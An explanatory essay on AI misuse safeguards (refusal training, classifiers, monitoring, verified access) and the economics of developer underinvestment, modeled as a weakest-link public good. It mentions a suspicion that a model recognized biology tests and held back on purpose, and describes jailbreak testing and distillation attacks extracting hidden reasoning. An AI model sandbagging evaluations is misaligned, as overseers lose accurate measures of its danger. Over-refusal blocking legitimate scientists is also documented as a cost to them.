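# Preventing AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks as a public good: why developers may free-ride, and the replies

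## What are misuse safeguards, and what is a public good?

Developers of advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use safeguards to keep their products from helping users carry out biological, chemical or large-scale cyber attacks. Some argue that a single developer's safeguards protect the public very little, because an attacker can turn to a less guarded rival or to a model that anyone can download, and that each developer therefore spends too little on them. This argument relies both on facts about attackers and rival models and on the economic theory of public goods.

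### The kinds of safeguard

A misuse safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop users from getting dangerous help from its model. Developers use several at once because, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), when one fails, another may still prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff.

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a nerve agent. This mostly deters casual or unskilled users. A more determined user may try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the training, so developers test for that. A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes running a fixed set of hostile prompts against the model with its other layers of safeguards switched off. Half the prompts came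 from an attacking model whose output had not been used in training, to check that Astra could resist more than the attacks it had been trained on. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

Refusal training can cause over-refusal, in which a model turns away ordinary users with harmless requests, such as a toxicology student or a worried parent. OpenAI reports, from its own measurements, that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely. But a new version does not automatically improve on the last. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the AI commentator thezvi, which quotes the system card at length, OpenAI found that the newer GPT-6.2 models were less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted the refusal boundary in response.

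Classifiers are separate programs that read what the user types and what the model writes, and intervene when either falls into a forbidden category. They matter most when a user has already persuaded the model not to refuse. Anthropic relies heavily on them in Claude Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of its newest model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's classifiers block penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weak points), the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and most biology research tasks. Older Claude models answer the blocked requests instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology.

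"Most biology research tasks" includes a lot of legitimate work, and a classifier has no access to the user's reasons for asking. Anthropic has spent much of 2026 trying to reduce false positives, the cases where a classifier blocks something it should have let through. In August it cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but kept virology and toxicology off limits. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in September because the model had become more capable, and accepted that the classifiers would keep blocking some benign work. Fable 5.2, released on November 9, had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says its protection is as robust as before. That percentage doesn't show how many legitimate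 requests are still blocked.

In account monitoring, staff and software look across many conversations for patterns that no single message reveals, then restrict or ban the accounts involved. It is best suited to stopping persistent or organized attackers. Most users never notice it, though they give up some privacy and run a small risk that the developer wrongly flags them.

The last kind is verified access, under which a developer relaxes the other safeguards for people it has checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations in biomedical research or security can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. OpenAI has a similar tier for authorized security work, Daybreak Red, which gives customers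 access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and it helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Defenders need such findings to repair the flaws, but attackers could use them to break in. The content of a request does little to distinguish the two groups, so the developer checks who is making it. This disadvantages legitimate users without an institution behind them, such as students, hobbyists and very small firms, along with anyone who can't wait for approval.

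### Closed and open-weight models

Nearly all of this depends on the developer controlling access to the model. With a closed model, users can reach the model only through the developer's own service, and the developer keeps the parameters private. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, alter them and run the model on their own machines.

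The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* how releasing a model's weights undermines misuse safeguards. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see who is using a copy, cut anyone off, tighten a safeguard after finding a weakness in it, or withdraw the model. This loss of control is permanent because downloaded copies keep working whatever the developer does next. Refusal training remains in the released weights, but people who hold them can often reverse it easily. AISI met very little resistance from safeguards when it tested recent open-weight models.

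Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifiers in August, weeks after release, and could have tightened them just as easily. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a more careful version later but cannot recall the first one.

Open-weight models have benefits, which AISI lists alongside the risks. A hospital or law firm can run one in-house without sending data to an outside company. Users pay only for computing, can adapt the model to a narrow task, and don't have to worry that a provider will change or retire it. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

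Closed models can also leak, through theft or distillation. A thief who copies the weights effectively has an unguarded model, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI count the security of weights among their protections. Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the second model can gain the first one's abilities without its safeguards, and that even ordinary coding answers may teach skills that carry over to attacks. The company worries most about a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it works through before answering, because those steps make especially good training data. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered such reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts on average, and from GPT-6.2 Astra, which has newer safeguards, in 0.2%. Attackers can still train on the visible answers,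 which a service has to give its customers.

### The attacks in question, and the developers' danger thresholds

Safeguards cover many harms, from fraud to self-harm. The dispute concerns the rarest and worst cases: biological and chemical weapons that could kill on a large scale, and cyberattacks that could disrupt a society. Both companies have defined the levels of ability at which a model becomes dangerous in these fields, and each judges its own models against its own definitions.

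Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and some of its commitments depend on what rivals do. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a known kind of weapon with potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic supposes there may be some hundreds of these experts in the world. CB-1 assumes a small group with modest skills, while CB-2 assumes a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs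 from leading universities, so the safeguards for CB-2 have to withstand more effort.

Anthropic has judged that its recent models have CB-1 abilities but fall short of CB-2. It reached this conclusion for Mythos 5.1, with "some uncertainty" about CB-2, and for Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026) of September 22. For Mythos 5.2, the newest, it again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. He quotes the evidence from the card. Teams of specialists worked with the model on demanding research problems, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, and 13 of the 16 people on the bacteriophage problem said they could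 not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of small variations on existing work. The time savings are estimates and opinions, but they fit the general trend, in which models save experts more and more time but still lack an expert's judgment.

Anthropic's cards treat cyber ability separately from the policy's formal risk judgments. Help Net Security reports that on a test built from 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%.

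OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, which has levels named High and Critical. In biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied that level to its earlier model GPT-5 at release as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains, Critical means that a model, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of heavily defended targets and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to get that rating, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, rates both of the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.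 The company has also begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology.

Outside testing gives some idea of what the cyber rating means. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, and asked models to obtain the encrypted form of an administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking an average of 15 hours and about $168 of computing, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN based on reporting in The Guardian. AISI ran the model with its cyber safeguards off, so the result measures abilities that those safeguards normally restrict, and the public would not get the same performance from the product. The network was smaller and simpler than a real one and had no security team watching it, but Britain's National Cyber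 Security Centre thought it was probably better protected than many real company networks.

The biology rating is harder to interpret. Scores on OpenAI's own tests for the High level fell slightly from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mix of gains and declines. thezvi suspects that the model recognized the tests and held back. That is a guess, though OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. If he is right, the ratings could understate the danger, and preventing misuse would depend more on the safeguards than the scores suggest.

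### Public goods, externalities and free-riding

In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A street lamp is a common example. Its owner cannot keep the light from passers-by who did not pay, and the tenth person to walk past gets as much light as the first.

An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others for which no money changes hands. It can be good or bad. If a household in a terrace sweeps its chimney, it lowers the risk of fire next door, and the neighbors pay nothing for this. If it doesn't, the neighbors bear part of the risk without compensation. A public good produces a beneficial externality for everybody at once.

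Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. For example, after a snowfall, some residents of a building clear the shared path while one stays indoors, then walks to work along it. He may value the clear path as much as anyone, but he can use it whether or not he shovels.

If a classifier stops someone who would otherwise have released a contagious disease, it protects many people who have never used the model, customers and staff of rival companies, and whole countries where the developer sells nothing. The developer cannot limit that benefit to its subscribers, and protecting one person from infection does not reduce the protection available to others. Preventing the attack is therefore a public good in the full sense, but the safeguard itself is not. The developer owns it and decides how strict to make it, and the burdens fall on the developer and its customers,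 including a biologist whose legitimate question is sent to an older model.

Preventing cyberattacks fits the definition less neatly. Almost everyone in the country gains when an attack on the electricity supply or the banking system fails, as with the epidemic. But a break-in at a single firm mainly hurts that firm and the people who deal with it, and they can buy their own protection. For example, companies on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code for flaws through a product called Claude Security, even if they have not gone through the verification program. Anthropic can withhold this service from those who do not pay.

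## Why would a developer spend too little on preventing attacks?

Anthropic can charge a company for finding flaws in its code, but it cannot send a bill to everyone who stayed healthy because one of its classifiers stopped an attacker. The argument that developers underspend on misuse safeguards starts from that difference. It goes like this:

1. A developer pays the whole cost of its own safeguards, including the business it loses when it refuses harmless requests.
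2. Most of the harm from a mass-casualty attack would fall on people outside the company, who don't pay it to prevent the attack.
3. An attacker whom one developer blocks can often get equally good help from another model.
4. A developer adds a safeguard only when its own benefit exceeds its own cost.

Conclusion: each developer spends less on safeguards than would be best for the public.

This combines two problems that people often treat as one. Suppose there were only one developer, so that attackers had no other model to try. Its safeguard would work perfectly, but the company would pay the full cost and get only a small part of the benefit. A selfish company might therefore skip a safeguard that was well worth buying from the public's point of view. This small-share problem disappears if the company cares about strangers as much as about its own profits.

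Even an altruistic company that counts every victim faces the switching problem. If nearly everyone it blocks gets the same help from a rival, its heavy spending prevents very little, and it could do more good by paying for disease surveillance. Anthropic raises a version of this worry in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach may not fully mitigate.

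The two problems need different remedies. Making a company pay for the harm its model contributes to would change a selfish company's decision, but it wouldn't stop attackers from moving to a rival. A credible promise that rivals will install the same safeguard would be enough for an altruistic company, but a selfish one might still find the safeguard too expensive. The word "free-riding" also fits the small-share problem better. Rivals can free-ride only on a safeguard that protects them, and if the attackers go elsewhere, it hardly protects anybody.

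### An example with four developers

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, offer equally capable models. For $50 million a year, each could buy a safeguard that stops every attacker who tries its model. All the attackers start with A, and together they cause $400 million of expected harm a year. Expected harm is the damage an attack would do multiplied by its probability, so a 1% yearly chance of a $40 billion disaster comes to $400 million. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be much larger or smaller.

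If only A buys the safeguard, and 90% of the attackers it blocks get equal help from B, C or D, harm falls by $40 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. If all four buy it, blocked attackers can't get that help from another of the four, and harm falls by the full $400 million at a total cost of $200 million.

The public would want the four companies to agree to this, but the companies might not. A company that bears 5% of the harm, through costs such as lawsuits or lost sales, gains $20 million from the agreement and pays $50 million for its part in it. Each company gains from the joint purchase only if it bears more than 12.5% of the harm, which is $50 million divided by $400 million. The four would then bear more than half of all the harm between them, which seems unlikely when most of the victims would have no connection to any of the companies.

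The table shows what A gains each year if it alone buys the safeguard, depending on how much of the harm it counts as its own and whether attackers switch. The safeguard costs $50 million in every case.

| | No attacker switches | 90% get equal help elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A counts all of the harm | $400 million | $40 million |
| A counts 5% of the harm | $20 million | $2 million |

A buys only if it is altruistic and attackers can't switch. Either problem is enough to stop it.

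A developer gains from buying the safeguard alone when *s* × (1 − *r*) × *H* is greater than *c*. Here *H* is the expected harm, *c* is the cost of the safeguard, *s* is the share of the harm that the developer counts as its own, and *r* is the fraction of blocked attackers who get equal help elsewhere. If *H* is $400 million and *c* is $50 million, an altruist, whose *s* is 1, should buy whenever *r* is below 87.5%. Its decision is quite sensitive to *r*. At 80%, it would spend $50 million to prevent $80 million of harm, but at 90% it wouldn't buy, because the safeguard would prevent only $40 million. A company with a 5% share wouldn't buy at any value of *r*, because it can never gain more than $20 million.

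The example overstates how well safeguards work, since real ones let some attackers through. It also assumes that the four companies control every model this capable. If someone had released an equally capable open-weight model, an agreement among the four would prevent much less than $400 million of harm. But the example also assumes that attackers can switch to a rival's model instantly and without difficulty, so it may understate how much a lone safeguard helps.

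### Earlier versions of the argument

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the small-share problem in AI. According to the paper, companies have an incentive to underinvest in safety when customers can't find out how safe a product is. Safety failures can also hurt people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a faulty vehicle. Product liability law and safety regulation exist partly to correct this, but the paper notes that it was uncertain who would be liable for harm that autonomous systems do to the public.

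Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) explicitly claimed in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that AI safety is a public good, though as a side point. Their main proposal was a public data trust that would control training data collected from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. They counted an AI system as safe if people could steer it and if it inhibited clear misuse such as political violence, and they reasoned that safety in this sense meets both parts of the definition of a public good.

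Chan and colleagues then applied this to training data that makes models safer, such as records of which answers people judge harmless. The data is expensive to collect, and each developer would rather someone else paid for it. Developers who spend longer collecting it may also fall behind those who don't. Chan and colleagues gave the example of Microsoft, the first major company to build a chatbot into its search engine, whose chatbot then behaved aggressively and manipulatively. They wanted the trust to fund such data and publish it. But they said their claim about competition depends on how customers react to safety, which they thought needed more study.

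A rival that trains on published safety data can benefit as much as the developer that paid for it, which is free-riding in the ordinary sense. But a classifier running on Anthropic's servers does not make OpenAI's models safer. Much of the later literature is also about knowledge. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes in a footnote that AI safety, as a public good, may be underfunded by default, and uses this to support an international research project. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) treats safety research as the public good and proposes a government fund that would top up developers' contributions, with larger top-ups for projects that more developers support. It would combine the fund with liability for developers, so that a handful of companies would have to coordinate instead of countless potential victims.

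*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) contains a similar idea about safety research, which has high upfront costs and produces results that benefit other companies. If the law required AI companies to join a mutual insurer, which its own customers own, it would in effect push them into a joint venture on that research. This could work well for research and still do nothing about attackers who switch to a model with weaker safeguards, because discovering a better safeguard doesn't oblige anyone to install it.

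Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, come closer to the argument about attacks. They define AI safety as measures against accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and give the small-share problem as the reason markets may provide too little of it. They report that the idea had spread through international statements in 2024, although these differed on what the public good was. In the Venice statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, it was safety protocols and ways of verifying them, while in the Manhattan Declaration it was scientific knowledge. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the public good from the privately held tools that produce it.

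They also borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members have enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do, and apply it to powerful states. In the four-developer example, if attackers could not switch, a company that bore more than 12.5% of the harm would likewise buy the safeguard whatever others did. If 90% of attackers switched, even a company that bore all of the harm would not buy it.

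The evidence that developers underspend is weaker than these papers might suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents systematic underinvestment as a straightforward consequence of free-riding. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, was more careful. It found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and based its concern on economic theory and research in other fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still said only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised", particularly when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace. A biological attack could be hard to trace because investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used.

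### What safeguards cost

The $50 million in the example stands for several kinds of cost. Anthropic has published its own measurements of some of them, but it has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards are cheap and accurate.

Classifiers use computing power on every message they read. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the version the company described in 2025 cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but raised computing costs by 23.7%. The company then tried a classifier that reads the user's message and the model's answer together, which more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the cost, Anthropic added a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal calculations, to screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to the classifier. The probe costs very little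 because it reuses work the model has already done. The whole system adds about 1% to computing costs, measured on the traffic of an older model, Claude Opus 4.0.

According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025. If all of that had gone on answering customers, an overhead of 23.7% would have cost at most $1.7 billion, and an overhead of 1% at most $73 million. The true figures must be lower, because part of the $7.3 billion paid for training models.

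If the $50 million safeguard in the example became cheaper in the same proportion, it would cost about $2.1 million. An altruistic A would then buy it alone even with 90% switching, since it would prevent $40 million of harm. A selfish A with a 5% share would gain $2 million, almost enough to cover the cost. Better engineering can therefore solve the switching problem for an altruist without any agreement, at least for the computing part of the cost.

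The cost of turning away legitimate customers has been harder to reduce. It looks small on average, since the 2025 classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and the newer ones refused 0.05% during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5. But specialists are wrongly refused much more often than the average user. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the earlier system, reports that the system wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26.05% of those in a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes but cost more to run.

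Anthropic then blocked more as its models became stronger. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of bioweapons questions was enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because it counts whole sessions and includes requests that Anthropic meant to block.

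The safeguards made the product noticeably worse for scientists. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards cut Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests, which moved it from second place to 94th. The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, where the model passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 22.0% of all tasks, including those that went to Opus 4.8.

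Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different developers' models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). This is one person's account of his own users, and it gives no number. Legitimate customers can switch as easily as attackers, so each wrong refusal costs the developer more.

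Businesses also objected to monitoring. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. thezvi reports that the prospectus discusses this as a problem, and he cites it as one reason revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. He also blames unpopular models and a strong new rival from OpenAI, so it's impossible to say how much revenue the retention rule cost. Anthropic has since changed course, and according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use that model with no retention until Anthropic finishes a system that keeps the data on cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The company also reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity.

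Staff costs are harder to estimate. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newer classifiers, and outsiders spent over 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's for possible rewards. At $300 an hour, those hours would cost about $800,000. The researchers and engineers who build the classifiers must cost far more, but the headcount that thezvi takes from the prospectus, about 5,300 people, is for the whole company and doesn't show how many of them work on classifiers.

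Delay may be the largest cost. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, and said it hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It released Fable 5 in June, and avoided a longer wait only by accepting safeguards that were too broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that holding the model back until the company had made much more progress on safeguards would have delayed it by "weeks or months". Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If it lost even 5% of its sales by holding back a new model, each week of delay would cost around $65 million in revenue, more than the safeguard in the example costs in a year.

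### Do customers pay to protect other people?

The argument assumes that the people a safeguard protects don't pay for it. Customers could still pay on their behalf, just as some shoppers pay extra for Fair Trade coffee to help farmers. Chan and colleagues considered a similar label for developers who use only the data trust's data. They said it would work only if customers could tell which developers had the label, some of them cared, and those who cared spent enough to cover the extra cost.

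Customers would have trouble checking a label for protection against attacks. A biologist notices when a model wrongly refuses a question, but no customer sees the attack that didn't happen, so customers would have to rely on outside testers to tell them whether one company's classifiers work better than another's. Customers also might not care. Chan and colleagues thought it plausible that people would keep using products that enable misuse because the products were useful.

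There is some evidence on the other side. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that failing to manage AI safety risks could hurt its brand and business. It also warns that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and that an incident at any frontier developer could hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Companies list many possible risks in such filings to protect themselves legally, so the warnings show that Anthropic recognizes the risk but not how large it is.

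Business customers may also want safety for their own reasons. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies an AI model and several competing companies build products on it. In theory, competition generally leads the companies building the products to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may still invest too little, because its customers pay it for only part of the value its safety work creates. The victims of an epidemic also have no contract with any of these companies.

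The claim that no customer pays to protect third parties is therefore too strong. The argument holds as long as customers pay less than the gap between what a safeguard costs the developer and what the developer gains from it. For A, buying alone with a 5% share and 90% switching, that gap is $48 million a year. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was $35 billion. At the 11% operating margin that thezvi gives for the third quarter, the company would need about $436 million in extra sales, a little over 1% of its revenue, to earn $48 million. A fairly small number of customers who preferred a careful developer could cover that, and a similar number who left over refused questions or stored data would cancel that gain.

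## Is protection only as strong as the least guarded model?

Whether anyone has a reason to contribute to a public good depends a lot on how the contributions combine. Four street lamps give about four times as much light as one. But in the example with four developers, one safeguard prevented $40 million of harm a year and four prevented $400 million, so four times the spending brought ten times the benefit.

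### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists traditionally assumed that the public gets the sum of what individuals provide. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) added a weakest-link rule, under which the public gets the smallest individual contribution, and a best-shot rule, under which it gets the largest.

Clearing snow from a shared path follows the sum rule, because every shovelful helps no matter who lifts it. Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link rule with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. As Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the whole island floods once the sea tops the lowest dyke, so that dyke sets everyone's level of protection. The best-shot rule applies when one success is enough for everybody, as when several laboratories look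 for a vaccine and the whole world can use the best one.

Hirshleifer found that free-riding does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more under the best-shot rule. A resident of Anarchia can't rely on a neighbor's high dyke, because the water comes in over his own low one. But a laboratory that gives up on the vaccine may lose nothing if another laboratory develops it. Hirshleifer also used the weakest-link rule to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

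Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators. In the model, each participant weighs the value they get from a working system against the cost of their effort. Under the sum rule, only the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does any work, and everyone else free-rides. Under the weakest-link rule, the participant with the lowest ratio determines how reliable the system is, because nobody gains by doing more than that person. If costs vary between participants, adding more of them tends to make a sum system more reliable, because the highest ratio is likely to rise, and a weakest-link system less reliable, because the lowest ratio is likely to fall.

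Many real goods fall between the sum and the weakest link. In 1993, the economist Richard Cornes built on Hirshleifer's work by analyzing what are now called weaker-link goods. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, gives the example of countries trying to keep out foreign plants and animals. A country that makes more effort than its neighbor still does some good, but each further step does less. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction also titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed how to express such cases as a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. The result is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest link if the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. With contributions of 2 and 5, the sum rule gives 7 and the weakest-link rule gives 2, while weights of 1 and 0.5 give 4.5.

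### What an attacker can still get

To see which rule fits misuse safeguards, give each AI model two numbers. Let *q* be how much the model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards, on a scale where the best model today scores 100. Let *s* be the share of that help that the model's safeguards remove, from 0 for no protection to 1 for perfect protection. An attacker can then get *q* × (1 − *s*) from that model. An attacker who knows every model and can use any of them takes the best offer:

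help = the largest value of *q* × (1 − *s*) among all available models

Suppose developer A has the frontier model, with a capability of 100, and the best open-weight model has a capability of 70 and no safeguards. The table shows what happens as A strengthens its safeguard.

| A's safeguard (*s*) | Help from A's model | Help from the open model | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
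| 0.1 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 70 | 70 |

A can remove at most 30 units, which it does at *s* = 0.3. Stronger protection costs A money and customers without removing more, because the attacker uses the open model instead. In general, extra strength stops helping once *s* reaches 1 − *n*/*q*, where *n* is the next-best offer. If A released a model at 140 while the open one stayed at 70, A would need *s* = 0.5 to bring its model down to 70, removing 70 units.

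If a rival, B, has an unguarded closed model at 95 and only A installs a safeguard, the attacker moves to B and loses only 5 units. If only B installs one, the attacker stays with A and loses nothing. If both do, with B's *s* at about 0.26, the attacker is left with the open model and loses 30 units, 25 of which depend on both companies acting.

Real safeguards are about as uneven as those in this example. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards vary greatly between developers, and warned that an attacker stopped by one model could try others.

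The formula gives a qualified yes. Protection is only as strong as the model that leaves the attacker with the most help after its safeguards are applied, and that can easily be the best-guarded model on the market. If A's safeguard removes half of the 100 and the best alternative is an unguarded model at 40, A's model still gives the attacker the most help, at 50. A weak open model at 20 makes no difference here, even though it has no safeguards at all.

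Anthropic does something close to the calculation in the table. When Fable's classifiers block a request, the company passes it to an older Claude model, so the user gets weaker help instead of none. If the older model is no more useful to an attacker than the best unguarded alternative, this adds no risk to the public. The older models also have refusal training, so an attacker should get even less from them.

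How much harm a cut in help prevents depends on how much help the attack needs, though. Suppose an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets at least 80 units. Cutting the help from 100 to 70 prevents that attack, but it would not prevent one that needs only 60. The threshold also determines whether A's safeguard is enough by itself. If the attacker can still get 95 units from B, A's safeguard alone removes only 5 units, which prevents an attack that needs 97 but not one that needs 80.

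### Why this is a coordination problem

People often describe free-riding as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess. If safeguards worked like that, each developer would want to drop its own safeguards even when it knew that all its rivals had kept theirs.

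The weakest-link rule gives a different game. Keep A at 100, B at 95 and the open model at 70, and suppose that each company can either do nothing or pay $20 million a year for a safeguard that brings its own model down to 70. Suppose also that each unit of help taken away from attackers is worth $2 million a year to each company, through things like avoided lawsuits. These figures are again invented. The yearly gains and losses are:

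| | B installs a safeguard | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs a safeguard** | A: +$40 million; B: +$40 million | A: −$10 million; B: +$10 million |
| **A does nothing** | A: $0; B: −$20 million | A: $0; B: $0 |

If A expects B to install a safeguard, A gains $40 million by installing one too. If A expects B to do nothing, A also does nothing, because it would lose $10 million by installing a safeguard alone. The same is true for B. This creates two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither company gains by changing its decision alone. In one, both companies install safeguards. In the other, neither does, and each is $40 million worse off. Neither company is tempted to drop its safeguard if the other keeps one, but each may fail to install one because it expects the other not to.

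If the companies can choose any strength, there are many more than two equilibria. Say A and B both have models at 100 and have cut the help they give an attacker to 85. If A alone cuts further to 80, it pays more and the attacker moves to B. If A alone relaxes to 90, the attacker gets 5 more units. That costs A $10 million and saves it only about $3 million, if the price of a safeguard rises in proportion to the help removed. So both stay at 85, and the same reasoning would keep them at 95 or 75. Varian, summarizing Hirshleifer, describes a range of equilibria with equal contributions, from zero up to a maximum that depends on the tastes of one participant.

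Some free-riding is still possible. If each unit is worth $2 million and only A installs a safeguard, B gains $10 million without doing anything, because A loses its 5-unit lead. B still prefers to install one too. At $750,000 a unit, B would get $3.75 million by doing nothing and $2.5 million by joining, so it does nothing. A expects this and doesn't install a safeguard either, so the result is the same as in a prisoner's dilemma. If each unit is worth only $500,000 to each company, neither would want a safeguard even if the other had one, so trust between them wouldn't solve this version of the small-share problem.

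The good equilibrium should be easier to reach when companies act one after another and can see what the others have done. Varian shows that his weakest-link game then has only one equilibrium, the best one, because the first company knows that the next will match it up to the level that suits both. He also finds that making whoever causes a failure pay for it, however careful they were, doesn't generally produce the right level of effort in such a system. Holding people liable only if they fall below a legal standard of care can, partly because everyone then knows which of the many equilibria to aim for.

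### When one participant will never contribute

All of this assumes that every participant could be persuaded. On Anarchia, a single resident who cares little about flooding can ruin the project. In Brooks's account, if one of two islanders builds no dyke, it makes sense for the other not to build one either, since the sea would come in from the unprotected side.

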